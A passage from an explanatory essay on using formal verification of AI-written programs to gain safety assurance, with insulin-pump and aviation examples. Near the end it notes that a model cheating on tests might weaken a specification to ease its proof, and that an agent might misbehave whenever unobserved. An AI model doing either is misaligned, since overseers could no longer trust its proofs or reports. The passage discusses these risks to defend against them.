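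The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with a narrow task and well-understood physics. An insulin controller might qualify, since researchers already have equations for how glucose responds to insulin and a clear idea of what is dangerous. A general assistant does not qualify, at least until someone can write down the outcomes it must never cause.

### Verified software written by AI

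Another option is to use the frontier model as a programmer and leave it out of the finished product. The model writes an ordinary program and a formal proof that the program meets its specification. A small, well-tested proof checker then verifies every step. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether the model was honest or understood the task.

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most products. In 2009, researchers verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has under 10,000 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years. By 2026, AI agents could write, in a matter of weeks, machine-checked mathematical proofs that would have taken specialists years. Software proofs are usually longer and more tedious than mathematical ones, but they need less invention, so they suit agents well.

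This avoids most of the problems neural networks pose for regulators. An inspector can trace each line of code to a requirement, and aviation's DO-333 standard already lets a developer use formal proofs in place of some tests. Europe's limit on learned components wouldn't apply, because the aircraft would contain none. A developer could have an AI system write a smaller, faster version of an approved algorithm and prove that the two always give the same output, which would leave no approximation error to assess.

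But the checker compares the program only with the specification it receives. For example, a program that never delivers insulin satisfies the rule that an insulin pump must never deliver more than half a unit above background in two hours. The developer can fix that by adding a rule about when the pump must deliver insulin, but other mistakes are harder to see. Suppose the specification requires the pump to stop when glucose falls below 3.9, which is right in millimoles per liter, but the sensor reports milligrams per deciliter. The pump would keep delivering insulin at a dangerously low reading of 50, because 50 is above 3.9, and the proof would still be correct.

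Published safety rules can contain errors too. Bagheri and colleagues' rule about giving more insulin when glucose is low appears to be mistaken, yet an AI system could have proved that a controller obeyed it.

A model that cheats on tests might also cheat on a proof by weakening the specification until the proof is easy. People should therefore write or at least approve the specification, and run the checker where the model can't alter it. They should also ask what the specification leaves out. If no rule mentions timing, for example, a program could meet every rule and still reveal a secret through how long it takes to answer.

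An older, trusted system helps developers find such mistakes. They can check whether it ever breaks the new specification, much as Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the collision-avoidance table. A violation may reveal a bug in the older system or a bad rule in the new specification.

Some functions, such as recognizing pedestrians or answering medical questions, have no specification precise enough to prove a model correct against. Verified software can still control what a learned model is allowed to do, for example by blocking an agent from changing any file outside one folder. That guarantee holds even if the agent recognizes every test and misbehaves whenever nobody is watching, though it doesn't cover what the agent writes inside the folder.
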